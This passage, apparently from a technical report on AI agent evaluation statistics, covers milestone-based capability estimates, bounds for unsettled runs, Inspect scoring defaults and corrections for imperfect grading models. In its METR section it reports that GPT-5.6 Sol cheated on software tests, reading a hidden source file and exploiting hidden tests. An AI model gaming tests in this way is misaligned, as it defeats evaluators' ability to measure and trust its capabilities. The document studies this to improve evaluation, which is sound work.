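The formula has a basis in information theory. A weight of 1/2 corresponds to one bit of help from the expert, and smaller weights correspond to more bits. The weights for a list of unlimited length add up to 1, as they would if exactly one option were right and each weight were the chance of finding it at that position. But often several options are right. If every action on the list would make progress, the agent needs no help and the weight should be 1, but the formula still gives 1/2. After ten such steps, it gives an agent that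 is certain to succeed a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of success, which is less than one in 1,000.

Højmark and colleagues point out that no conversion table can fix this. An evaluator can lengthen an easy task with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", each of which adds at least one bit. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, although the agent's chances of completing the two are very different. Importance sampling, a method for making estimates from deliberately unrepresentative samples, requires a different weight, which is the probability that the agent would take the action by itself divided by the probability of the action under the expert's guidance.

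In their test, the expert chose from 16 options at each step, and the researchers averaged the estimates from three attempts per task. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, even though the average left out failed attempts. Its highest estimate was 13.8%, for a task that agents completed about three quarters of the time. In the simplest task, agents had to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it through eight milestones. They succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was only 0.4%, the value the method gives when the expert picks the first option eight times in a row. The hardest task received a higher estimate, 0.8%, so the method is unreliable even for ranking tasks by difficulty.

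The procedure can still be useful without the formula. It works for tasks with no obvious milestones, and the expert's guidance may reveal a rare ability that unguided runs would not. The evaluator can then record an assisted completion and list the expert's choices.

### What ten failures at every milestone can support

Sometimes the agent fails every trial at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues saw this when they tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a task called "Implement paper". Each model failed all ten unguided trials at each of the task's four milestones. The team reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance that one complete trial would succeed.

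That limit does not apply to an agent that keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the same record to ask how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. An intruder has to start over if the target detects every failure, throws the intruder out and changes the passwords, while a programmer who saves each finished part loses only the time spent on the latest try.

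The calculation starts with the highest success rate that fits the record. If the agent has the same chance p of success at every milestone, all 40 trials fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so the evaluator can reject any higher common rate with 97.5% confidence. The four rates may differ, but among all combinations that fit the record equally well, equal rates have the largest product, p⁴, which is about one in 16,600.

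Under a full reset, the agent completes the task only by passing all four milestones in four consecutive attempts. With a budget of B attempts, such a series can end at attempt 4, attempt 5 or any later one up to attempt B, which makes B − 3 possible positions. For each position, the chance that all four attempts succeed is at most p⁴. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so:

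P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) × p⁴

With p at 8.8%, the right-hand side stays below 1% if B − 3 is at most 166, which allows 169 attempts. This bound slightly overstates the risk because it counts some impossible series. An agent that passes two milestones and then fails has used three attempts, and no successful series can start at the second or third of them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues accounted for this in a computer-assisted calculation and found that the record supports 185 attempts but not 186, because equal rates of 8.8% would then give a risk just above 1%.

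If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes at any point within the budget. With a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same 40 failures therefore support a budget of only ten attempts.

Many real tasks fall between these extremes. With a single save point after the second milestone, the agent needs two separate pairs of consecutive successes. There are (B − 2)(B − 3)/2 ways to place the pairs, so the simple bound allows only 20 attempts, and the save point removes most of the protection that the full reset provided.

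The paper also varies the amount of testing, the number of milestones and the acceptable risk. The table uses the simple bound for a full reset and an exact calculation for an agent that keeps its progress, at 97.5% confidence throughout.

| Record, with no successes | Acceptable risk | Attempts if a failure erases everything | Attempts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trials at each of 4 milestones | 1% | 15 | 6 |
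| 10 trials at each of 4 milestones | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 20 trials at each of 4 milestones | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 10 trials at each of 4 milestones | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| 10 trials at each of 3 milestones | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 10 trials at each of 6 milestones | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the trials from 10 to 20 multiplies the permitted attempts by 14 under a full reset, but does not quite double them when progress is kept. The number of milestones matters even more, and an evaluator who wants a model to look safe can abuse this by dividing the same task into more pieces. The division is legitimate only if each piece is a separate obstacle that the agent has to overcome.

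Save points also affect where an evaluator should test. If an agent has a 1% chance at each milestone, it needs about 100 attempts to pass one milestone, but about a million to pass three in a row without a save point. In 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly pass the single milestone but is unlikely to pass all three in a row, so further tests of the single milestone would add little. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, for very small risks, the most efficient plan puts nearly all the trials on the long stretches without save points and spreads them evenly over the milestones within them.

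### The assumption behind the certificates

The estimate that a full run succeeds less than once in 16,600 attempts comes from only forty short trials, and it depends on the assumption that the milestone chances multiply. Showing the same limit directly, at the same level of confidence, would take about 61,000 full runs without a success.

That in turn requires what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's rates in every situation it reaches by itself, whatever has happened before. The trials do not test this. An agent may find a prepared state unfamiliar and do better in one it created, where it knows which files it changed and why. It may also learn from failures, so that its hundredth attempt is better than its first. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot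 succeed by another route, although Højmark and colleagues found many successes by other routes even in tasks they had chosen for their fixed order.

Multiplying the success rates for each milestone can also give a wrong estimate when the successes share a cause. In a two-milestone example adapted from the paper, one network in 20 runs an old program that lets the agent pass every milestone on the first try, and the agent always fails on the other networks. An evaluator who uses a fresh network for every trial will measure about 5% at each milestone, which gives a product of 0.25%. The agent's real chance of passing both on a random network is 5%, because any network that lets it pass the first milestone also lets it pass the second. With four milestones, the product would be one in 160,000 and the real chance would still be 5%.

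Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present the 169, 185 and ten attempts as conditional calculations and make no claim about how safe the two Gemini models were. An evaluator who publishes such a certificate should state the reset rule next to the number and explain why it applies to the agent's real environment. Assuming a full reset would be hard to defend for most software tasks, since an agent can usually save files and read its own notes.

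### What to use partial progress for

A milestone estimate is better evidence that an agent is dangerous than that it is safe. If the evaluator has checked the milestones and started the trials from states the agent reached itself, a high estimate means that at least one route to full success works fairly often. Other routes can only add to that chance. A developer who has promised extra safeguards once the success rate reaches 1%, and gets an estimate of 3%, has good reason to introduce them without waiting for a complete run. An estimate of 0.01% is a much weaker reason to do without them, because the agent might succeed by a route the evaluator left out.

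Tracking progress at separate milestones can also help a developer prepare safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind links dangerous capability levels to test scores, so that it can forecast when a model will reach those levels and prepare safeguards accordingly. If successive models pass the third milestone of the hacking exercise in 2%, 8% and 20% of trials, the developer can see that the milestone is becoming less of an obstacle. The developer cannot tell from these rates when the first full success will come, since the fourth milestone may be much harder.

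An evaluator who estimates full success from partial progress should report the estimate separately from the count of runs, and should list the milestones, the number of trials at each milestone, and the origin of the prepared states. The evaluator should also report some full runs, graded by the final result alone, because the agent is free to choose its own route only in full runs. In the running example, the eight verified successes in 20 full runs already give a direct estimate, so multiplying milestone rates would add unnecessary assumptions.

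## Computing a success rate when some runs are unsettled

To compute a success rate from the 20 full runs in the running example, an evaluator has to decide how to treat the three unconfirmed successes. The evaluator can count them as failures, count them as successes, drop them, give each one a probability of being real, or report the lowest and highest possible rates. The same choice arises for unscored runs.

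### The lowest and highest possible rates

Let n be the number of runs, s the number of verified successes and u the number of unsettled runs. Suppose that t of the unsettled runs really succeeded. Nobody knows t, but it cannot be less than 0 or more than u. The share of runs that succeeded is (s + t)/n, so:

s/n ≤ share of runs that succeeded ≤ (s + u)/n

With 8 verified successes and 3 unsettled runs out of 20, the success rate is between 40% and 55%. If an expert reviews one of the three, confirming it as a success raises the lower bound to 45%, while rejecting it reduces the upper bound to 50%.

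These bounds hold however the unsettled runs turned out, but only if the other verdicts are right. If one of the eight verified successes was actually a failure, the true share could be as low as 35%.

The bounds also describe only these 20 runs. To estimate the system's success rate, the evaluator has to account for sampling error. The exact 95% interval for 8 successes in 20 runs is 19% to 64%. A system with a true rate below 19% would produce eight or more successes less than 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate above 64% would produce eight or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. For 11 successes, the interval is 32% to 77%. Because the real number of successes is between 8 and 11, the evaluator takes the lower end of the first interval and the upper end of the second. The resulting range, 19% to 77%, has at least 95% confidence however many of the three unsettled runs were real successes.

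That range is 58 percentage points wide. If an expert settled all three runs, it would shrink to about 45 points. With the same proportion unsettled, ten times as many runs would shrink it to about 29 points (33% to 62%), but no number of runs could shrink it below 15 points (40% to 55%).

Unsettled runs can also make it impossible to rank two systems. Suppose a second system has nine verified successes and one unsettled run out of 20, so its bounds are 45% and 50%. The first system could be 10 points behind (40% against 50%) or 10 points ahead (55% against 45%), even before accounting for sampling error.

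### Choosing a single figure

Every rule that gives a single figure amounts to assigning some value q to each unsettled run and computing (s + qu)/n.

| What the evaluator does with the unsettled runs | Value of q | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 0 | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Drops them | 8/17, or 0.47 | 8 / 17 = 47% |
| Gives each a 60% chance of being real | 0.6 | 9.8 / 20 = 49% |
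| Counts them as successes | 1 | 11 / 20 = 55% |

Dropping the runs amounts to using the success rate of the other 17 as q.

Counting each unsettled run as its probability of success is best if there is evidence for that probability, such as experts' verdicts on a random sample of similar runs. Without such evidence, 0.5 is only a guess, and the resulting 47.5% looks more precise than the bounds but contains no more information.

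Clinical trials often count unknown outcomes as failures. Researchers testing ways to quit smoking usually count participants they cannot reach as smokers. In HIV trials that use the US Food and Drug Administration's Snapshot method, a patient counts as a success only if a blood test in a set period shows that the drug has suppressed the virus. Patients without a test in that period do not count as successes, but the results table lists them on a separate line from patients whose virus was still detectable.

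Joel Gallant and colleagues (2017) reported such a trial in *The Lancet*. After 48 weeks, 92% of patients on a pill containing bictegravir had a suppressed virus, 1% did not, and 7% had no result. For a pill containing dolutegravir, the figures were 93%, 3% and 4%. With missing results counted as failures, the dolutegravir pill was ahead by about a point. Dropping them would put the bictegravir pill ahead, by about 99% to 97%. Neither difference is large enough to show that one drug works better, but which pill ranks first depends on how missing results are treated.

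Counting unknown outcomes as failures gives a cautious estimate of a single success rate, but it biases comparisons against the group with more unknown outcomes. If one AI model writes longer proofs than another, experts will probably leave more of its proofs unconfirmed, and the model will score lower even if just as many are correct.

The rule also has a justification in medicine that it often lacks in AI evaluation. A patient who stops taking a drug because of its side effects has not been helped by it, so it is fair to count that outcome as a failure. But a crash in the grader does not show that the agent failed.

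### When dropping runs is safe

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p. Let a be the share of real successes that end up unsettled, and b the share of real failures that do. The settled successes then make up p(1 − a) of all runs, and the settled failures (1 − p)(1 − b). After dropping the unsettled runs, the evaluator will, on average, report a success rate of about:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

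Dropping unsettled runs gives the right success rate if successes and failures are equally likely to be unsettled, because the remaining runs then contain the same proportion of successes as the full set. Otherwise the result is wrong, unless the system always succeeds or always fails. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeeded, but experts could not finish checking 20 of those 50 because the proofs were too long. Dropping the 20 gives 30/80, or 38%. If the grader had instead crashed on 20 of the 50 failures, dropping them would give 50/80, or 63%.

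A power cut at the grading computer could well affect successes and failures equally, but many other faults would not. For example, a long log is more likely to exceed a grading model's limits, and long logs tend to come from hard tasks. In the login task, only patches that pass the tests can become unconfirmed, so dropping the three runs would probably make the success rate too low.

An evaluator can estimate a and b from a sample of runs whose true outcomes experts have established. Medical researchers record the same kind of information about diagnostic tests in a three-by-two table, which has an extra row for tests that gave no usable result. Here is such a table for an imaginary grading model.

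| Verdict of the grading model | 50 runs that really succeeded | 50 runs that really failed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 36 | 4 |
| Failure | 4 | 41 |
| No verdict | 10 | 5 |

In this table, a is 20% and b is 10%. Including the last row also lowers the share of successes that the grading model recognised, from 36 of 40 (90%) to 36 of 50 (72%).

In a 2012 *BMJ* paper, Georg Schuetz, Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey measured the effect of that row for CT scans that look for narrowed heart arteries. Many studies had left out unreadable scans, but the researchers could calculate the results both ways for 26 studies covering 2,298 patients. The scans detected 98.2% of patients with the disease when the unreadable ones were left out and 92.7% when an unreadable scan of a sick patient counted as a miss, which made the share of missed patients about four times as high.

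In forensic science, the treatment of inconclusive results has an even larger effect. David Baldwin and colleagues (2014) at the Ames Laboratory asked 218 firearms examiners to decide whether cartridge cases, the metal shells that a pistol ejects, came from the same gun, which the researchers already knew. In 2,178 comparisons, the cases came from different guns. The examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 of these, wrongly declared a match in 22, and called 735 inconclusive.

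| How inconclusive findings count | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptable answers | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Not at all | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| As errors | 757 / 2,178 | 35% |

President Obama's science advisers used the 1.5% figure in a 2016 report on forensic methods. But dropping the inconclusive findings is hard to defend as neutral, because they were far from random. Examiners called only 11 of 1,090 comparisons (1%) inconclusive when the cartridge cases came from the same gun, compared with 34% when they came from different guns. One reason may be that some laboratories do not let examiners rule out a gun based on fine marks alone.

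Critics of these studies, including the psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, object to treating every inconclusive finding as acceptable. Under that rule, an examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would have an error rate of zero. Defenders of this practice are right that an inconclusive finding does not falsely tie a suspect to a gun, but it may deprive an innocent suspect of evidence that would clear him. A grading model could likewise get a very low error rate by answering "Unknown" on difficult cases, so an evaluator should publish the share of runs without a verdict next to the verifier's error rate.

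### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how far these choices can move a headline figure. METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first times experts on each task, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates. In a simple version:

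P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

Here h is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When h equals H, the chance of success is one half.

A small example shows why a few disputed runs can change H so much. Suppose a model succeeds in eight of ten runs on four-hour tasks. In another ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds legitimately in two, fails in three and passes five by cheating.

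| Treatment of the five runs | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80% | 20% | 8 hours |
| Dropped | 80% | 40% | 12 hours |
| Successes | 80% | 70% | 141 hours |

When the five runs count as failures, the success rate crosses 50% between the two task lengths, so there are data on both sides of the estimate. When they count as successes, the rate is still 70% at 16 hours, so the evaluator has to extend a gently sloping curve far beyond the longest task to reach 50%. If the model had cheated in all ten of the 16-hour runs, dropping them would have left only the four-hour tasks, and one success rate cannot determine both H and β.

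The real figures follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon as follows.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR explains that dropping the runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks. A strong model solves most short tasks, so they are little help in finding where its success rate falls to half. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it doesn't. The suite had few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it that January, 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person at least eight hours. Only five would take 16 hours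 or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the interval around 71 hours is too wide to be useful. The 11.3-hour figure comes from METR's usual rule, but it may be too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly. It could also be too high, because METR would have counted any undetected cheating as success. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

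Sol's rank also depends on the rule. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR still had to judge whether Sol could automate AI research. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate such research. This approach is reasonable when a measurement fails, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so the conclusion is less independent than a sound measurement by METR would have been.

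The length scale adds uncertainty. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. The assumption held fairly well outside that range, but the suite has so few tasks above 16 hours that it provides almost no evidence about difficulty at 270 hours.

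METR also drops some human outcomes. It averages the times of people who completed a task and leaves out those who failed, who might well have needed longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a forum post from November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the omission affects individual models' horizons much more than the trend.

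In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data. But some of the new tasks are more open-ended, which makes success harder to establish and could leave more runs unsettled.

### What a disputed success shows

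The run in which Sol extracted the hidden source code shows that the model can find and read a file it was not supposed to use, but not whether it could have written the code itself.

Models plausibly cheat mainly when they cannot solve a task honestly. If so, cheating would be evidence of inability, which would support METR's usual rule. But according to Transformer, OpenAI attributes Sol's rule-breaking in ordinary coding work to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. A model with those habits could also cheat on tasks it could solve.

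A disputed success is a failure for a firm that needs the work done within its rules, but it may be a real success for an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do to a computer network. An agent that gets in with a stolen password has still got in, even if the test's designers meant it to use a different flaw. The success should count if the shortcut would also exist outside the test. Stealing a password passes this test because real companies have passwords that intruders can steal. Finding the answer to a programming problem in a hidden file does not, because a programmer with an unsolved problem has no such file.

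Some shortcuts are evidence of a skill other than the one being tested. Sol's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. The evaluator should record this as evidence of hacking ability, even if the run gets no credit for programming.

Suppose the log search in the running example had shown that two of the eight successful patches were copied from a published repair. There would then be six verified successes, two disputed ones and three unconfirmed ones. The share of runs that repaired the program by permitted means would be between 30% and 45%, and the share that produced a working patch by any means would be between 40% and 55%. If the evaluator wants to know how often the system would have succeeded had it kept to the rules, the two disputed runs also count as unknown, so the bounds are 30% and 55%. Repeating the disputed runs with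 the shortcut removed would be better evidence on that last question than any rule for counting the old runs.

### Which runs Inspect leaves out

Evaluation software applies many of these rules by default. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, published in 2026 for its Inspect software, treats a run according to what went wrong. If the tested model gives a wrong answer, refuses, or ignores the required format, the answer scores zero and stays in the denominator. If a grading model returns a verdict that Inspect cannot read, Inspect leaves the answer unscored and excludes it from the denominator. If the scoring program crashes, Inspect records the error separately and gives no score.

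The policy's example has four answers: one is right, one is wrong, one causes a scoring error and one receives an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the first two. The bounds would be 25% and 75%. The summary lists only the answer with the unreadable verdict as unscored, so a reader who relies on that count will miss the scoring error. Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error by default, so this result appears only if the evaluator has set it to continue.

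An error can also interrupt the agent before scoring begins. Inspect has an optional setting to score whatever the agent had completed. If an error had interrupted the third answer and Inspect had scored the unfinished work as wrong, the accuracy would be one in three.

Excluding runs where the grader failed avoids blaming the model for the grader's errors, but it biases the result if those failures depend on whether the answer was right. This can happen with panels of grading models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation page *inspect_ai.scorer*, more than half of a panel must now give the same grade, or the answer is unscored. For example, a panel of three that returns one "correct", one "incorrect" and one unreadable reply produces no verdict. Under the previous rule, the most common grade counted, and the order in which the evaluator had listed the models decided ties.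 Graders presumably disagree most on difficult answers, so the answers left unscored under the new rule are unlikely to be a random sample.

Inspect can also import verdicts from human experts. By default, it leaves answers without a verdict unscored and calculates accuracy from the rest. If the experts began with the shortest proofs and ran out of time, the accuracy would measure the system's performance on short proofs. The evaluator can avoid this by setting Inspect to report an error whenever a verdict is missing.

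Missing values also affect the reported precision. When each answer has several separate scores, Inspect can skip the missing ones, but according to its documentation, two evaluations may then have different standard errors only because they had different amounts of missing data. Evaluators who want a constant denominator can enter zeros instead, as suggested in the documentation, but this counts every missing score as a failure.

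Averaging can hide an unscored run. Evaluators often run a system on each task several times, and Inspect by default averages those runs into one score per task before it counts unscored tasks. If one of two runs is correct and the other has no verdict, the task gets a score of 1.0, and the summary shows one scored task and no unscored ones.

The running example consists of 20 attempts at a single task. If the evaluator recorded the three unconfirmed successes as unscored and the partial completions as incorrect, Inspect would report an accuracy of 8/17, or 47%, with one scored task and no unscored ones. The summary would not show that three runs were missing. The log still contains a separate score for each of the 20 attempts, so the evaluator can recover the three runs and report the bounds of 40% and 55%.

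## Checking a sample to estimate how many apparent successes are real

In the running example, experts could probably settle the three unconfirmed runs with a few more days of work. In an evaluation with thousands of runs, a grading model may be the only verifier that has checked most of them. If the evaluator treats all those runs as unsettled, the bounds on the success rate are too wide to be useful. It is better to have experts check a random sample, measure how often the grading model was wrong, and use that error rate to correct its pass rate.

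### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grading model passes 120 of a system's 200 runs, a raw success rate of 60%. The evaluator can pay for 60 expert reviews, and randomly selects 40 passes and 20 failures.

| Grading model's verdict | Runs | Checked by experts | Found correct | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 120 | 40 | 30 (75%) | 120 × 0.75 = 90 |
| Failure | 80 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 × 0.10 = 8 |
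| Total | 200 | 60 | 32 | 98 |

The corrected success rate is 98/200, or 49%. Dividing the 32 correct runs by the 60 checked runs would give 53%, which is too high because the experts checked a third of the passes but only a quarter of the failures.

To find the standard error, let W be a group's share of all the runs, p the share of its sample that experts found correct, and n the size of that sample. The variance of the corrected rate is the sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n over the two groups:

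0.6² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 40 + 0.4² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 20 = 0.0024

Taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. This formula does not account for the large part of each group that the experts checked. Multiplying each term by the unchecked share of its group (two thirds of the passes and three quarters of the failures) reduces the standard error to 4.1 points. The 95% interval for the share of these 200 runs that succeeded is then 41% to 57%.

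The system's success rate is less certain, because another 200 runs would have turned out differently. Adding the sampling variance for 200 runs, 0.49 × 0.51 / 200, raises the standard error to 5.4 points and widens the interval to 38–60%.

Neither interval accounts for mistakes by the experts. If the experts and the grading model overlook the same kind of error, checking more runs will not reveal it. The intervals also do not apply to other tasks, and they are only approximate when a sample contains as few as two successes.

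The grading model still saves experts work. Without its verdicts, they would have had to review about 86 of the 200 runs, chosen at random, to estimate the share of successes as precisely as they did with these 60.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a solution in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives and illustrates it. The solution requires the test's *sensitivity*, which is the probability that it detects a real case, and its *specificity*, which is the probability that it gives a negative result when there is no disease. For a grading model, sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects.

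In the example, an estimated 98 runs really succeeded, and the grading model passed 90 of them, so its sensitivity is 90/98, or 91.8%. It rejected 72 of the 102 real failures, so its specificity is 70.6%. Every pass is either a real success that the model recognised or a failure that it wrongly accepted:

pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

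true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.600 + 0.706 − 1) / (0.918 + 0.706 − 1) = 0.306 / 0.624, or 49%. This matches the earlier estimate because both calculations use the same estimated counts. Computing sensitivity and specificity directly from the 60 checked runs (30/32 and 18/28) would instead give 42%, because passes make up a larger share of those runs than of all runs.

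The denominator is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes real successes and real failures equally often. The difference between two systems' raw pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J. With the grading model in the example, two systems whose true success rates were 20 points apart would have pass rates only about 12 points apart. The model would also overrate any system with a true success rate below about 78% and underrate any system above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for this bias.

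The correction can be very imprecise when the error rates come from a small sample. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In separate data, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, and more than half of the positive results were probably false positives. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If two had tested positive, the formula would have given an impossible prevalence of about −1%.

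### When experts check only the passes

Although most real successes are among the apparent ones, spending the whole budget on checking those would miss any real successes that the grading model rejected. If the experts had checked only the 40 passes and the evaluator had counted all 80 rejected runs as failures, the estimate would be 90 successes, or 45%. The grading model's sensitivity would appear to be 100%, because the checked runs would include no real successes that it had rejected. Its specificity would appear to be zero, because it had passed all ten failures in the sample.

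Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It is common in studies of screening tests, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976–1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% (50/55) and a specificity of 58% (35/60).

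The standard correction applies the cancer rates from the biopsies to the patients who did not have one, just as the evaluator applied the 75% and 10% to the unchecked runs. This gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The sensitivity falls to 57%, which means the scan misses more than 40% of cancers. The specificity rises to 91%, so most healthy patients get a normal result.

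The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few patients. It would be 87% if the biopsies had found one cancer among the 40 normal scans, and 77% if they had found two. In the 200-run example, one correct run more or fewer among the 20 rejected runs the experts checked would change the success rate by only two points, to 51% or 47%. But the 95% interval for 2 out of 20 reaches up to about 32%, so the grading model may have rejected anywhere from the two real successes the experts found to about 25.

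### Using error rates from other data

The 75% and 10% in the example depend on how often the system succeeds, so they shouldn't be reused for later evaluations, even though measuring a grading model's error rates only once would save a lot of expert time. Suppose the same grading model judges a weaker system with a true success rate of 20%. The grading model will pass about 42% of the runs, but only 44% of those passes will be real. An evaluator who still assumed 75% and 10% would estimate a success rate of 37%.

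The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct answer, 20%, if the grading model had the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the grading model and its prompt stay the same, although they acknowledge that an answer's length or style can influence the grading model's verdicts. In practice, the assumption often fails. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that grading models were more likely to accept a failed run from a stronger agent than from a weaker one.

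Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can badly distort a comparison. Fiedler tested two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one grading model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

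The grading model could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38). A formula that divides by J greatly magnifies this mismatch. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference between the two values with an interval. A large difference rules out using shared error rates, but a small one does not prove that using them is safe. On mathematics questions, Gemma 3 was only 0.3 points ahead, but the correction with shared error rates put it 8.9 points behind, even though the interval for the difference in J included zero.

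Replacing the grading model is easier than replacing the system under test, because the evaluator can run the new grading model on answers experts have already checked and measure its error rates without paying for more reviews.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general method, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. It takes the grading model's average score and subtracts the model's average error, measured on the runs that experts checked. In the 200-run example, the grading model's verdicts overstate success by 25 points among the passes and understate it by 10 points among the failures. The average error is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 10 = 11 points, and subtracting this from 60% again gives 49%. The method also works when the grading model gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict.

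A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grading model. When experts check a simple random sample of the runs, the formula is:

estimate = success rate found by experts + λ × (pass rate on unchecked runs − pass rate on checked runs)

If the sample happens to contain fewer passes than the other runs, the second term raises the estimate. The evaluator chooses the weight λ that minimises the estimate's variance. If the grading model is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' verdicts. In the same case, the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero.

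Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples, if the checked runs are a random sample of the runs under evaluation. The formula uses the experts' verdicts only to measure the grading model's errors, not as direct evidence of the success rate. When the grading model gives pass-or-fail verdicts, the most precise method is to replace each of its verdicts with the share of real successes among the checked runs that received that verdict. The calculation on the 200 runs used this method.

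Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it remains unbiased when the checked runs have a different success rate from the runs under evaluation. But an evaluator with a fresh random sample should follow Chen and colleagues' recommendation. If the evaluator has only old expert verdicts on another system, prediction-powered inference is biased in general, and the Rogan–Gladen formula works only if the error rates are stable.

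### How well the corrections have worked

Lee and colleagues tested their correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They used the human votes on 10% of the comparisons to correct a grading model's verdicts on the rest. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models they studied. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

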